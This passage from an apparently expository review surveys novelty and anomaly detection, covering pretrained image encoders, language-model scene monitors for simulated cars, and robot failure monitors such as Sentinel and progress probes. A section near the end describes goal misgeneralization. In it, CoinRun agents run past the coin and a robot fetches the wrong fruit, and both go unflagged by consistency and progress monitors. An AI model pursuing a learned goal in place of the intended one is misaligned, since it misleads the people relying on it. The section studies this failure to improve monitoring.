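Garrepalli's oracle analysis suggested that both encoders and scores needed improvement. Li and colleagues later measured how much encoders improve with larger networks and broader pretraining. They compared how well twelve networks separated ImageNet from the new categories in ImageNet-OOD. The largest was a version of DINOv2, which Meta trained without category labels on a very large collection of web images.

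Even with the largest network, the oracle, a classifier trained on labelled examples of these same novelties, had an AUROC below 0.95. It ranked a familiar image as more novel than a novel one in over 5% of pairs, which Li and colleagues call an irreducible error. As networks grew, they were extremely slow to gain features that distinguish these novelties.

The best of six ordinary scores always did worse than the oracle, and the gap remained large in the biggest networks. Choosing the most useful directions of the representation with hindsight closed much of the gap. Scale therefore helps more with features that are missing than with features that are encoded but unweighted. A larger network is more likely to encode the unicycle's wheel, but it also encodes many more features that a detector would have to ignore.

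### Pretrained features before and after fine-tuning

Stanislav Fort and colleagues found in 2021 that large pretrained networks improved the detection of near novelties, but that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) could reduce the advantage. Experiments on narrow collections of images have since shown what pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute.

*Domain Feature Collapse* used eleven image collections, each from a single domain, such as colon tissue, satellite photographs, playing cards or yoga poses. A random third of the categories in each collection served as novelties from the same domain. Novelties from other domains included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. If the paper's theorem is right, a broadly pretrained network should still have the domain features that a single-domain classifier loses.

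The proposed remedy works in two stages. A filter first measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours among the training images, using the representation of a small DINOv2 network that has had no fine-tuning. It flags anything further away than 99% of the training images are. Images that pass go to an ordinary detector, which uses the fine-tuned classifier's representation. These are the average shares of novel images accepted as familiar (FPR@95), leaving out a collection of rocks:

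| Nearest-neighbour detector | New categories, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 as pretrained | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Filter, then fine-tuned DINOv2 | 65.2% | 3.2% |

The pretrained network almost never mistook a house number for colon tissue, but it accepted 79.7% of unfamiliar tissue, only modestly better than the 95% that guessing would accept. Fine-tuning the network to separate the known tissue types helped it detect unknown ones, but also made a quarter of the images from other domains look familiar. The filter recovered most of that loss.

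One objection is that DINOv2 may have seen digits and house numbers during pretraining. The researchers therefore included chest X-rays, which they assumed were new to the network, as was colon tissue. With colon tissue as the familiar domain, DINOv2 accepted only 0.1% of the X-rays. The filter did much worse with the rocks as the familiar domain and a different classifier, accepting about half of the images from other domains. A few odd training images, including one of a marble countertop, had widened the range of distances it accepted.

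Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, found the same contrast on eight collections. DINOv2 without fine-tuning accepted 1.09% of images from other domains and 81.21% of those from new categories. After training on one domain, on six of the eight collections, the classifier's 2,048 features varied in only about as many independent directions as there were categories. Even so, in 38 of 40 tests, images from other domains showed more activity outside those directions than familiar images did. Training had weakened the information about the domain without erasing it, a milder result than the theorem's complete collapse.

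They then trained classifiers to reproduce the part of DINOv2's representation that the category labels do not explain. With this training, the share of images from other domains that three distance-based detectors accepted fell by about 11 to 13 percentage points. Accuracy on the original task did not fall, so the encoder had room for the extra information, but ordinary training had not required it to keep that information.

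A representation that concentrates on the known categories can sometimes help detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite work by Harun and colleagues in which clustering each category more tightly helped detectors but hurt the network's performance on shifted data. These results are compatible if tight clusters make a novel input easier to detect when the encoder places it between clusters but harder to detect when the encoder places it inside one.

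### Encoders that ignore corruption

Broad pretraining can also teach a network to disregard things. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, compared three pretrained encoders with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. CLIP had learned to match images with text, DINOv2 had learned from images alone, and ResNet-50 was an older image network. For each encoder, Bhuyan fitted diffusion models to the representations of familiar images and treated low likelihood as a sign of novelty. Each encoder had two variants of the detector, and the table gives the AUROC of the one that scored higher, along with a combination of all three encoders:

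| Encoder | House numbers | New categories | Corrupted familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

DINOv2 was the best encoder for detecting new categories, but it performed close to chance on images with blur, noise and other corruptions. Bhuyan attributes this to training that made its features insensitive to corruption. That insensitivity helps it recognise a cyclist through a dirty lens, but also makes the dirt hard to detect from its features.

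A nearest-neighbour score on the same DINOv2 features did better on corrupted images, reaching 0.867, but it still accepted 75% of them at the usual threshold. The encoder had therefore discarded less information than the diffusion model's 0.569 suggests.

To combine the encoders, Bhuyan converts each score to a rank among familiar images and uses the most anomalous of the three ranks. This catches any novelty that stands out in at least one encoder's scores, but it also raises more false alarms. If three independent detectors each flag 5% of familiar images, together they flag about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each can flag only about 1.7%, so including an encoder that can't detect a particular change makes the others less sensitive to it. In Bhuyan's tests, dropping DINOv2 slightly improved the detection of corruption and of house numbers. When the familiar data had 100 categories instead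 of ten, the combination scored 0.806 on house numbers, compared with 0.903 for CLIP alone.

Bhuyan also found a way to predict an encoder's blind spot without any novel data. He blurred familiar images, added noise to them and measured how much their likelihood fell. Six detectors ranked in the same order by the size of this fall as by their later success at detecting corruption. Engineers could run a similar check for rain or a failing sensor, but only for changes they can think of and simulate.

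### Recognising a collection instead of a novelty

The experiments so far measure novelty detection by AUROC, which a detector can also raise by recognising where the pictures came from. This is why the linear detectors that Lee and Kang fitted to examples of novelty lost most or all of their advantage on collections outside the training data.

The loss depended on whether a detector could learn which known categories the novel images resembled, not on ordinary overfitting. When Lee and Kang gave small networks the same 13 inputs and increased the number of adjustable parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the result on unseen collections barely changed.

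They showed this by giving a linear detector the distances from each image to all the known categories. When the distances came in a fixed order, the detector could learn, for instance, that novel images tend to lie near tabby cats. Sorting them from smallest to largest kept the same numbers but hid which category each belonged to. Rules about particular categories are little help on a different collection, so the penalty on ImageNet for not having trained on the collection being tested was larger with the fixed order (8.33 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100) than with the sorted distances (3.11).

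Lee and Kang's result suggests caution about benchmarks in which familiar and novel images come from different sources. A broader representation also encodes more about photographic style, framing and background, and any of these may separate two collections whether or not the objects in them differ in kind. Tests on new categories from the same domain avoid most of this problem, and pretrained features did worst on those tests. The result does not show that the gains from pretraining are illusory, because Lee and Kang changed the score and left the encoder alone.

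### Choosing which layer to use

A network's last layers are usually the most specialised, so a novelty detector may get a broader representation from earlier layers. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* tests this on Faster R-CNN, a network that draws a box around each object in a scene and names it. Its early stages, called the backbone, extract general image features, while the later stages only locate and name the known categories.

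The researchers measured the distance between each box's representation and those of known objects, layer by layer. They compared each box only with familiar boxes of similar size, keeping boxes cut off by the edge of the image separate, because size and cropping change the distances even for familiar objects. One network had learned everyday objects from the PASCAL collection, and the other had learned road users, signs and traffic lights from driving footage. These are the average AUROCs:

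| Layer | Everyday objects | Driving footage |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest backbone stage tested | 0.868 | 0.896 |
| Last backbone stage | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| First layer of the box classifier | 0.602 | 0.882 |
| Second layer of the box classifier | 0.650 | 0.866 |
| Logits | 0.769 | 0.841 |

Detection improved through the backbone, then worsened in the layers that serve only the known categories. This fits the four-step argument, since the same image passes through every layer and only the training pressure on each layer differs. The paper notes that a classifier trained on a late layer can still extract some of the information needed for detection, so the decline does not prove that the later layers erase it.

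Using the last backbone stage made it possible to flag a giraffe that Faster R-CNN had classified as a horse with 96% confidence, but a zebra that looked like a horse was still treated as familiar.

The researchers also checked whether their method was recognising the source of the images. They placed boxes on empty background and tested whether the score still separated familiar collections from novel ones, which it should not do if it responds only to objects. In most pairings the AUROC stayed within six points of 50, the value expected from guessing. It reached 73.5 with PASCAL as the familiar data and OpenImages as the novel data, so some of the apparent success on that pairing did not come from detecting novel objects.

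The benchmark also provides no evidence about cases like the unicycle, where a familiar person rides an unfamiliar vehicle and most of the features inside the box would be ordinary. Its novel images show objects such as giraffes and pizzas, and exclude any object from a known category. People are a known category for both networks, so none appear in the novel images.

### Understanding acquired in advance

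Better classifiers are often better novelty detectors, but this doesn't show that detecting novelty requires understanding, because the same features can help with both classification and detection. A feature for the shape of a wheel helps a classifier tell a bicycle from a pedestrian. It may also help a detector flag a unicyclist as unusual, even if the detector encodes nothing about how bicycles or unicycles move.

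Detection of other domains is the clearest evidence against the comprehension claim. DINOv2 separated chest X-rays from colon tissue almost perfectly without being trained on any diagnoses. The evidence from new types of tissue is less clear. The best detectors for these used features trained to distinguish the known types. The comprehension claim would predict this, but so would the encoding claim, because a detector can't identify a type of tissue as new if its representation doesn't encode the differences between types. An experiment could separate the two claims by keeping the features fixed and varying only what the system is taught about the consequences of each type. Training better classifiers wouldn't separate them, because it changes both the features and the knowledge.

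Pretraining nevertheless weakens the original hope that novelty detection would spare a machine from learning about the open world. Engineers who download DINOv2 avoid most of the work, but only because Meta has already trained the network on an enormous sample of that world, which arguably supplies much of the necessary learning. Pretraining is still worthwhile, since one network can serve thousands of applications and its makers need not anticipate each one.

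What the representation covers depends on which images were in the sample. Meta gathered DINOv2's images years after electric unicycles went on sale, so the network may well have learned from pictures of them. A fair test for the car from 2010 would use a network pretrained only on images from before that year. The chest X-rays are a partial substitute for that test, but they differ from colon tissue far more obviously than a unicyclist differs from a pedestrian.

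Pretraining data can contain little that is relevant to a specialised field. In *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on one example per category. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.6 percentage points on tasks close to the pretraining data, but the average gain was near zero on more distant tasks, including medical scans and industrial inspection. They conclude that the models lacked the features needed to separate those categories.

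Yet the same models could often describe what they failed to classify. One model could not name the defect pattern on a semiconductor wafer but could describe a ring-shaped concentration around its edge. The language part of such a model receives the image through its vision encoder, so the encoder must have kept the ring in some form. "Absent" therefore seems too strong, at least for features like this one. Chen and colleagues used such descriptions of a few labelled examples to build a list of traits for each category, then classified new images by matching them to the lists.

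Their experiments concern classification, but the approach suggests how a broad model might help with the unicycle. The model could describe a person standing upright with a wheel between the feet, even if it had never learned the word "unicycle". To flag the rider, the car would then need to have learned that pedestrians do not usually have a wheel there, and it could have learned that from pictures from 2010.

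## Tests on robots, simulated cars and game-playing agents

A truck carrying switched-off traffic lights has caused Tesla's Autopilot to disengage, while the car's display showed a stream of lights passing through the vehicle. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses these two cases to introduce semantic anomalies, in which familiar things appear in an unusual combination.

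A detector that examines objects one at a time could not have helped, because the lights on the truck were real traffic lights and the software recognised them correctly. Even a perception system that estimated its own uncertainty perfectly would report high confidence and raise no alarm. Common driving-image datasets do not separate working traffic lights from ones that a driver should ignore, so training on them does not reward a network for encoding the difference.

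The image classifiers in the earlier experiments lost features of objects. The Teslas seem to have encoded the features of the traffic light but not the fact that a truck was carrying it. The encoding claim still applies, but it has to cover the relations in a scene as well as the objects.

### Describing the scene to a language model

Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect such relations. They recreated both Tesla cases in CARLA, a driving simulator, and added drives with strange objects in the next lane, such as an elephant or an aeroplane. The drives contained 50 anomalies in all. The simulated car obeyed any stop sign or traffic light that its camera detected. Stopping is usually the safe response to an alarm, but here the failure was that false signs and lights made the car stop in the middle of intersections or on the freeway.

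The monitor ran twice a second, in three steps:

1. An object detector called OWL-ViT searched the camera image for phrases from a prepared list, which paired objects with settings such as "near the road". It produced a written description of the scene.
2. A prompt asked the language model four questions about each object: whether it is common on roads, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it might cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
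3. The model then classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

The prompt included a worked example in which a car might mistake a pedestrian's bright green balloon for a green light. The language model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is far behind current models, so its reasoning errors are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with other kinds of detector is more relevant today.

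One rival was the Mahalanobis distance, computed on features from an object detector like the car's own. The other, SCOD, estimates how uncertain the object detector is about its output, given the data it trained on. The table gives the share of anomalies that each monitor caught, and the share of ordinary observations that set off a false alarm:

| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards | Traffic lights on trucks | Strange objects | All anomalies | False alarms |
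|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 22% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 7% |

SCOD's 63% on the trucks is partly accidental because the simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck. The car's perception system often failed to detect it, so those scenes also contained ordinary perception errors. The strange objects looked like cartoons, which probably improved the Mahalanobis distance's results.

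The scoring favors monitors that raise many alarms. The researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms per observation. Independent random alarms on 22% of observations would catch about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. Real alarms come in clusters, so this overstates the problem, and the Mahalanobis distance caught only 48% under the same scoring with nearly the same rate of false alarms. A second run provides better evidence. When the researchers replaced OWL-ViT's output with correct descriptions of each scene, the language model caught every anomaly, with 8% false alarms.

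So most of the errors came from the description, which the monitor could not check. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested how well the monitors detected mistakes by the car's object detector on ordinary drives. They set the thresholds of the other two monitors, SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance, to give false alarms about half the time. SCOD detected 80% of the mistakes and the Mahalanobis distance 39%. The language model detected 9%, with false alarms on 42% of the correct observations, which is worse than raising alarms at random. It received only a list of objects and had no access to the car's perception.

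This monitor would probably miss the electric unicycle for the same reason. If the nearest phrase on OWL-ViT's list is "a pedestrian on the road", the language model will receive the same description it would for an ordinary pedestrian, which is a common scene, so the difference is lost before the model begins reasoning.

A later test clearly showed that the monitor depends on its list of phrases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) collected twelve real scenes that had confused automated cars, including a truck carrying traffic lights, a horse-drawn wagon and a police officer directing traffic. Four language models judged the scenes from OWL-ViT's descriptions. But someone had already identified what was unusual, because the list included descriptions of these anomalies, such as "maintenance truck carrying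 portable traffic lights". The models' confidence that a scene was anomalous still ranged from 5% to 95%. For the police officer, two models gave over 80% and the other two gave 10% or less. The reported results cover only anomalous scenes, so they don't show how often the models would have flagged ordinary ones.

### A fast detector and a slow judge

Asking a large language model about every scene is also slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage system called AESOP. The first stage detects that something is unusual, and the second assesses whether it matters.

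The first stage does no step-by-step reasoning. A language model turns the description of each scene into an embedding, and the system keeps the embeddings *e*₁, …, *e*_N of scenes in which the robot had worked normally. In the simplest version, the novelty score of a new scene with embedding *e* is

*s*(*e*) = −max_i (*e*_i · *e*)/(‖*e*_i‖‖*e*‖),

the negative of its cosine similarity to the most similar past scene. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds that of 95% of the normal scenes.

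An alarm starts the second stage, in which a larger language model reasons in words about whether the robot should carry on or take one of several fallback actions. Meanwhile the robot follows a path that keeps those fallbacks possible, because it could otherwise lose them while waiting for an answer. In 500 simulated drone flights with a hazard, AESOP always reached the landing place the language model chose. A planner that also prepared fallback routes but did not account for the model's delay did so in 23% of flights.

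A real drone had to land on a red box. When an unfamiliar keyboard appeared on the ground, the first stage raised an alarm, and GPT-4 correctly judged that the landing could go ahead. When another drone was sitting on the box, GPT-4 sent the landing drone elsewhere. The first stage took about a twentieth of a second, including object detection, while GPT-4, queried over the internet, took 19 seconds to reason through its answer.

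Sinha and colleagues tested the first stage on the billboard and truck scenes from CARLA. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scenes passed, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Monitor | What it received | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding from Mistral (7 billion parameters) | correct object descriptions | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
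| Embedding from MPNet (110 million parameters) | correct object descriptions | 69% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Embedding from CLIP | camera images | 86% | 5% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | camera images | 89% | 10% | 0.90 |
| SCOD | features of an object detector | 40% | 6% | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance | features of an object detector | 40% | 13% | 0.64 |

The comparison of the first two rows with GPT-4V is uneven because the researchers corrected the object descriptions by hand. With OWL-ViT's uncorrected descriptions, the Mistral embedding's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.70, below GPT-4V's. OWL-ViT had learned from real photographs and often described a real stop sign in the simulator as a picture of one, which removed the distinction the monitor needed.

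CLIP needed no descriptions, but its result depended on the roads being familiar. The record of normal scenes included the routes where the anomalies later appeared. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes, CLIP's false alarms rose from 5% to 57%, because it flagged unfamiliar streets as well as strange situations. The Mistral embedding's false alarms rose only to 19%. It worked from written descriptions, which leave out details such as the colour of the houses and the angle of the sun, so it could not respond to them. People excluded such details when they decided what the descriptions should mention, much as a designer does when training an encoder to ignore lighting.

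### Does the embedding understand the scene?

AESOP gives the comprehension claim one of its clearer tests, because it separates noticing an anomaly from judging it. Sinha and colleagues compared the two jobs in an invented world of written scenes for a flying taxi. At noticing anomalies, the small MPNet embedding reached an accuracy of 0.93, against 0.86 for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. Judging whether an anomaly was dangerous was much harder for small models:

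| Model judging danger | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 0.90 |

Llama 2 has over sixty times as many parameters as MPNet but performed close to chance. If noticing novelty took about as much understanding as handling it, a model as small as MPNet should not have detected it well. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Llama 2 had to answer immediately and the embedding detectors could use a record of normal scenes, which the other models lacked. But the record's advantage is relevant, because a record of what is normal can replace a good deal of reasoning about what is odd.

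A defender of the comprehension claim can reply that the detectors still rely on understanding, which the language models acquired in training. MPNet and Mistral learned from enormous amounts of text written by people who know where traffic lights belong. On this view, the embedding places "a traffic light on a truck" far from "a traffic light at a junction" because training captured something about both. The difference between the two models gives the reply some support. MPNet did worse as the number of objects in a CARLA scene grew, up to a point, while Mistral, the larger and more capable model, stayed steady and was better at detecting one odd relation among many ordinary things. The detectors also needed a wide range of normal experience. In the flying-taxi world, a flock of birds could pass as a single flying bird unless the record also contained things like blimps and small drones.

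The reply seems right about the source of the detector's ability, but it doesn't establish the comprehension claim, because an embedding can separate the two phrases without containing anything about how the truck will move or what the car should do. AESOP's results do support the encoding claim and extend it from objects to relations. The detectors that used the object detector's own features lacked a good representation of the relation and did badly, while the Mistral embedding had one and did well as long as the descriptions were correct. For scenes that people can describe in a sentence, the hard part was getting a correct description from the camera images.

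Judging scenes from outside also has a practical limit. In another experiment by Elhafsi and colleagues, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. Some of the extra objects resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a purple head when the blocks were purple. The language model flagged 86% of these lookalikes and only 16% of the other objects, which is close to what people did. But it did not predict when the arm would fail. With a lookalike on the table, it raised an alarm in 83% of the failed attempts and 90% of the successful ones. The arm failed about 30% of the time even with nothing extra on the table, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for empty space, and a sensible observer could not have foreseen those failures from the scene.

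### Robots that check their own plans

The robot's own behavior may give better warning of such failures. If it changes its plan every half second, something is probably wrong, whatever objects are on the table. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that uses this idea. Sentinel needs some recordings of successful runs and a description of the task, but no examples of failure.

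Many robot-control networks, called policies, plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. If a robot plans sixteen movements and carries out eight, its next plan starts where the ninth movement would have begun. The two plans therefore overlap, and a monitor can compare them.

Comparing one plan with the next would cause false alarms, because there may be several good ways to do the same thing. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce a left-hand plan and then a right-hand one by chance. Sentinel's consistency check, called STAC, therefore draws many plans each time and compares the two distributions. If both times half the plans go left and half go right, nothing has changed. The score after *j* comparisons is the running total

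η = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*_j,

where each *D* is a statistical distance between the old and new distributions over the movements that overlap. A robot that dithers adds to the total faster than one that works smoothly. Agia sets the threshold from the totals of successful runs, which limits false alarms on similar runs to a chosen rate. Like the guarantees from conformal prediction, this places no limit on missed failures.

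STAC can sometimes distinguish novelty that matters from novelty that doesn't. In one simulated task, two robots closed a box together, and Agia tested them on boxes whose size and shape differed from those in training. The policy still succeeded on 41% of the unfamiliar boxes. A detector that measured how far the policy's internal representation was from its usual range flagged all of these successes along with the failures. STAC caught 99% of the failures and passed 93% of the successes. It had no information about boxes and checked only whether the policy's plans were consistent, so this crude judgement of relevance required much less than the comprehension claim suggests.

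STAC can miss failures in which the robot's plans stay consistent, such as when an arm stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. On tests made up mainly of such failures, it caught only 44%. Sentinel pairs STAC with a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress, using a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit. Together they caught 93% of these failures, but false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. In 20 attempts by a real robot to push a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm.

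The video check relies on outside understanding of what a closed box looks like and roughly how long closing one should take. It also needs images over time. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of the video, it flagged every run, including the successful ones.

Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not predict them. That is often good enough for a robot arm, where a late alarm results in a spilled drink. But a car that has classified a unicyclist as a pedestrian can follow a consistent plan to turn across his path, and make good progress on it, until they collide.

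### Monitors that read or predict progress

Papers from 2026 tested monitors on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, replaced Sentinel's video check with a reading from inside the robot's own network. They fitted a linear function to the network's internal activations in successful runs, so that it estimated the share of the task still to do. That share is 1 at the start of a run and 0 at the end. If successful runs last μ seconds on average, the novelty score at time *t* is

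*s* = (estimated share left) − (1 − *t*/μ).

For example, if a task usually takes 20 seconds, 25% of it should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the score is 0.35, and the robot is well behind schedule.

The researchers compared this probe with other monitors on π₀.₅, an openly available robot model, in six simulated tasks. They also trained each monitor on three of the tasks and tested it on the other three. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones:

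| Monitor | What it examines | Needs failed runs | All six tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | internal activations | no | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE, a trained failure classifier | internal activations | yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| FAIL-Detect, a novelty score | internal activations | no | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FAIL-Detect | camera images | no | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| FIPER's action score | uncertainty of planned actions | no | 0.793 | 0.843 |
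| STAC | consistency of planned actions | no | 0.477 | 0.482 |

Both versions of FAIL-Detect, which score how unusual the robot's situation is, worked well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones, presumably because everything about a new task looks novel, including the successful runs. The progress probe's performance hardly changed between familiar and new tasks. It measures whether the robot is on schedule, and being on schedule means much the same thing in most tasks.

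The probe's alarms came late. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it had caught none of the failures by a quarter of the way through a run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. On a real arm with six tasks, its average AUROC was 0.78, the best of the monitors tested, but it reached only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the score was usually higher when things were going well. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations may barely change. If the encoding claim is right, we should expect this kind of failure. With only 20 runs per task, though, the exact figure means little. The probe also scored 0.84 on pouring when that task was left out of its training.

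STAC did no better than guessing in simulation and scored 0.45 on the real arm. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also found it weak on π₀, an earlier model in the same family, with a balanced accuracy of 0.578. Agia had tested STAC on smaller policies, each trained for one task. Large pretrained models may more often fail in a steady, confident way, which could explain STAC's weaker results on them. FIPER's result suggests that planned actions still contain useful information about failure, so STAC may be weak because it checks only their consistency.

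*ReAP* tries to give earlier warnings by looking ahead. One network, trained on successful and failed runs, estimates risk from the current camera image. A second network predicts how the representation of that image will change if the robot makes the movements it has just proposed, and the system estimates the risk of the predicted result too. It raises an alarm if either estimate is too high. On the robot model OpenVLA, looking ahead moved the average alarm from 45% of the way through a run to 33%, counting a missed failure as 100%. Balanced accuracy rose less, from 0.744 to 0.770.

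Some knowledge of consequences therefore made detection earlier more than it increased the number of detections, roughly as expected if noticing and understanding are partly separate. Early warning is often what matters on a road. But *ReAP* has to learn from failed runs, so it is best suited to kinds of failure that somebody has already recorded. On π₀, a much simpler score measuring only how novel the observations were had about the same balanced accuracy (0.874 against *ReAP*'s 0.865), although its alarms came slightly later.

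### Doing the wrong task well

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, showed another weakness of progress monitors. It used a probe of this kind as a novelty detector. Partway through simulated runs, the researchers blurred the robot's camera image, added noise, shifted the colours or blocked part of the view. The estimated progress stalled, and the probe separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.96, although it had never been trained on disturbed images.

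When the researchers replaced "pear" with "apple" in a request to put the pear on a plate, the probe's estimates stayed almost the same. The robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials with a swapped word. In another test, they kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested fruit and another object. The robot picked up the right fruit in only 3 of 18 trials, apparently because it had memorised where to reach.

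A robot that fetches the pear when asked for the apple moves smoothly and consistently and makes steady progress, so neither STAC nor this probe would be likely to raise an alarm. The researchers could make a probe respond to the instruction by training it on instructions with swapped words, labelled as no progress. But the new probe, which read a deeper layer, explained only 33% of the variation in progress on normal runs, compared with 95% for the original.

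The pear is a small case of goal misgeneralization. This happens when an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one throughout training, then competently pursues the learned goal where the two differ. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put it somewhere else, trained agents often run past it to the right-hand end.

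Plaut and colleagues studied whether game-playing agents can avoid goal misgeneralization by asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They found that a simple heuristic detected goal misgeneralization better than sophisticated detectors did. In CoinRun, asking for help improved the agents' results, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask tended to do so only after they had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

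CoinRun closely matches the toy case of the car that recorded only which side of the road a person was on. In training, running right always led to the coin, so the agent never needed to find it. If the agent's representation leaves out the coin, a more sophisticated score can't help, which may be part of why the more sophisticated scores improved results so little. The theorem about asking for help also would not apply here, because the agent's representation places a level with the coin on the left close to one with the coin on the right.

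The coin is still visible on the screen, so a monitor outside the agent could notice that the agent has missed it. A vision-language model like the one in Sentinel might do this, provided that somebody told it the coin was the goal. Otherwise, an agent that runs confidently to the end of the level would look successful. A monitor given the goal would need far less skill than the agent, because seeing that a player has missed the coin doesn't require being able to play the game.

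## Surprise in animals, people and video-prediction models

Fruit flies can tell that an odour is new to them using a circuit that holds no information about where the odour comes from or whether it is dangerous. This is probably the strongest apparent counterexample to the argument. *A neural data structure for novelty detection* (Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues, 2018) showed that the circuit works much like a Bloom filter, which programmers use to check whether an item is on a long list without storing the list.

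A Bloom filter normally starts as a row of 0s, but it is easier to compare with the fly if we swap the 0s and 1s, so that it starts as a row of 1s. To record an item, the program uses fixed, arbitrary rules to compute a few positions from it, and sets those positions to 0. To check an item, it computes the positions again. If any still holds a 1, the item is certainly new. If they all hold 0, the item is probably old, although other items may together have set all of those positions to 0.

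The fly's version has five steps:

1. About 50 types of receptor in the nose respond to an odour, so it enters the circuit as 50 numbers. The next layer of neurons evens out their overall level, which makes a faint whiff and a strong one look similar.
2. The signals pass to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each adds up the signals from about six receptor types, chosen more or less at random.
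3. An inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of Kenyon cells. The remaining 100 or so form the odour's tag.
4. A single output neuron, which signals novelty, receives input from 350 of the Kenyon cells. About 20 of these belong to any one odour's tag.
5. Smelling the odour weakens the connections from those 20 cells, so the output neuron responds less the next time. The unused connections gradually strengthen, so an odour the fly has not met for a long time becomes novel again.

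In the simplest model, a connection has strength 1 until an odour uses it and 0 afterwards, and the novelty score is the average strength of the active cells' connections. If a new odour shares 15 of its 20 cells with an earlier one, it scores 5/20, or 0.25. If it shares only two, it scores 0.9. Recordings from the output neuron fit this well. Its response to a second odour had a correlation of 0.91 with how much the two odours differed in receptor activity, though only a few pairs of odours were available.

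### Does the fly escape the encoding claim?

Two odours that affect all 50 receptor types identically get the same tag, so after smelling one, the fly will treat the other as familiar. Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha (2022), in *A neural theory for counting memories*, removed very similar odours before testing a related model, because such odours have overlapping tags and animals may need training to tell them apart. People have the same kind of limit. They cannot smell methane, so gas companies add a sulphur compound that people can smell.

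The circuit avoids one step of the argument because its mostly random wiring does not keep only the features that some task required. But evolution still influenced what the fly can smell, and the wiring is not entirely random. *Drosophila olfaction* (2022) reports that signals from food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. These biases favour some features over others, which any measure of similarity must do according to the ugly duckling theorem.

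The fly is good evidence against the comprehension claim, at least for smells, but its relevance to cameras is less clear. Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues also tested their filter on computer data. On a set of 5,000 image descriptions, its scores had a correlation of 0.535 with the true novelty, compared with 0.345 for an earlier filter designed to respond to similarity. But they defined true novelty as the distance to the nearest stored item. The test therefore shows that the circuit can estimate this distance with little computation, but not that the distance is the right measure of novelty. If the inputs were raw pixels, for example, the filter would flag a familiar street at dusk as novel.

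The filter would probably also miss small additions. It responds to cells that earlier odours left unused, whereas image classifiers, according to the familiarity hypothesis, respond to the absence of familiar features. But a faint new smell mixed with a strong familiar one may hardly change which cells are in the top 5%, much as adding wings to a picture of an elephant may hardly change the classifier's elephant logit.

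### Kittens raised among stripes

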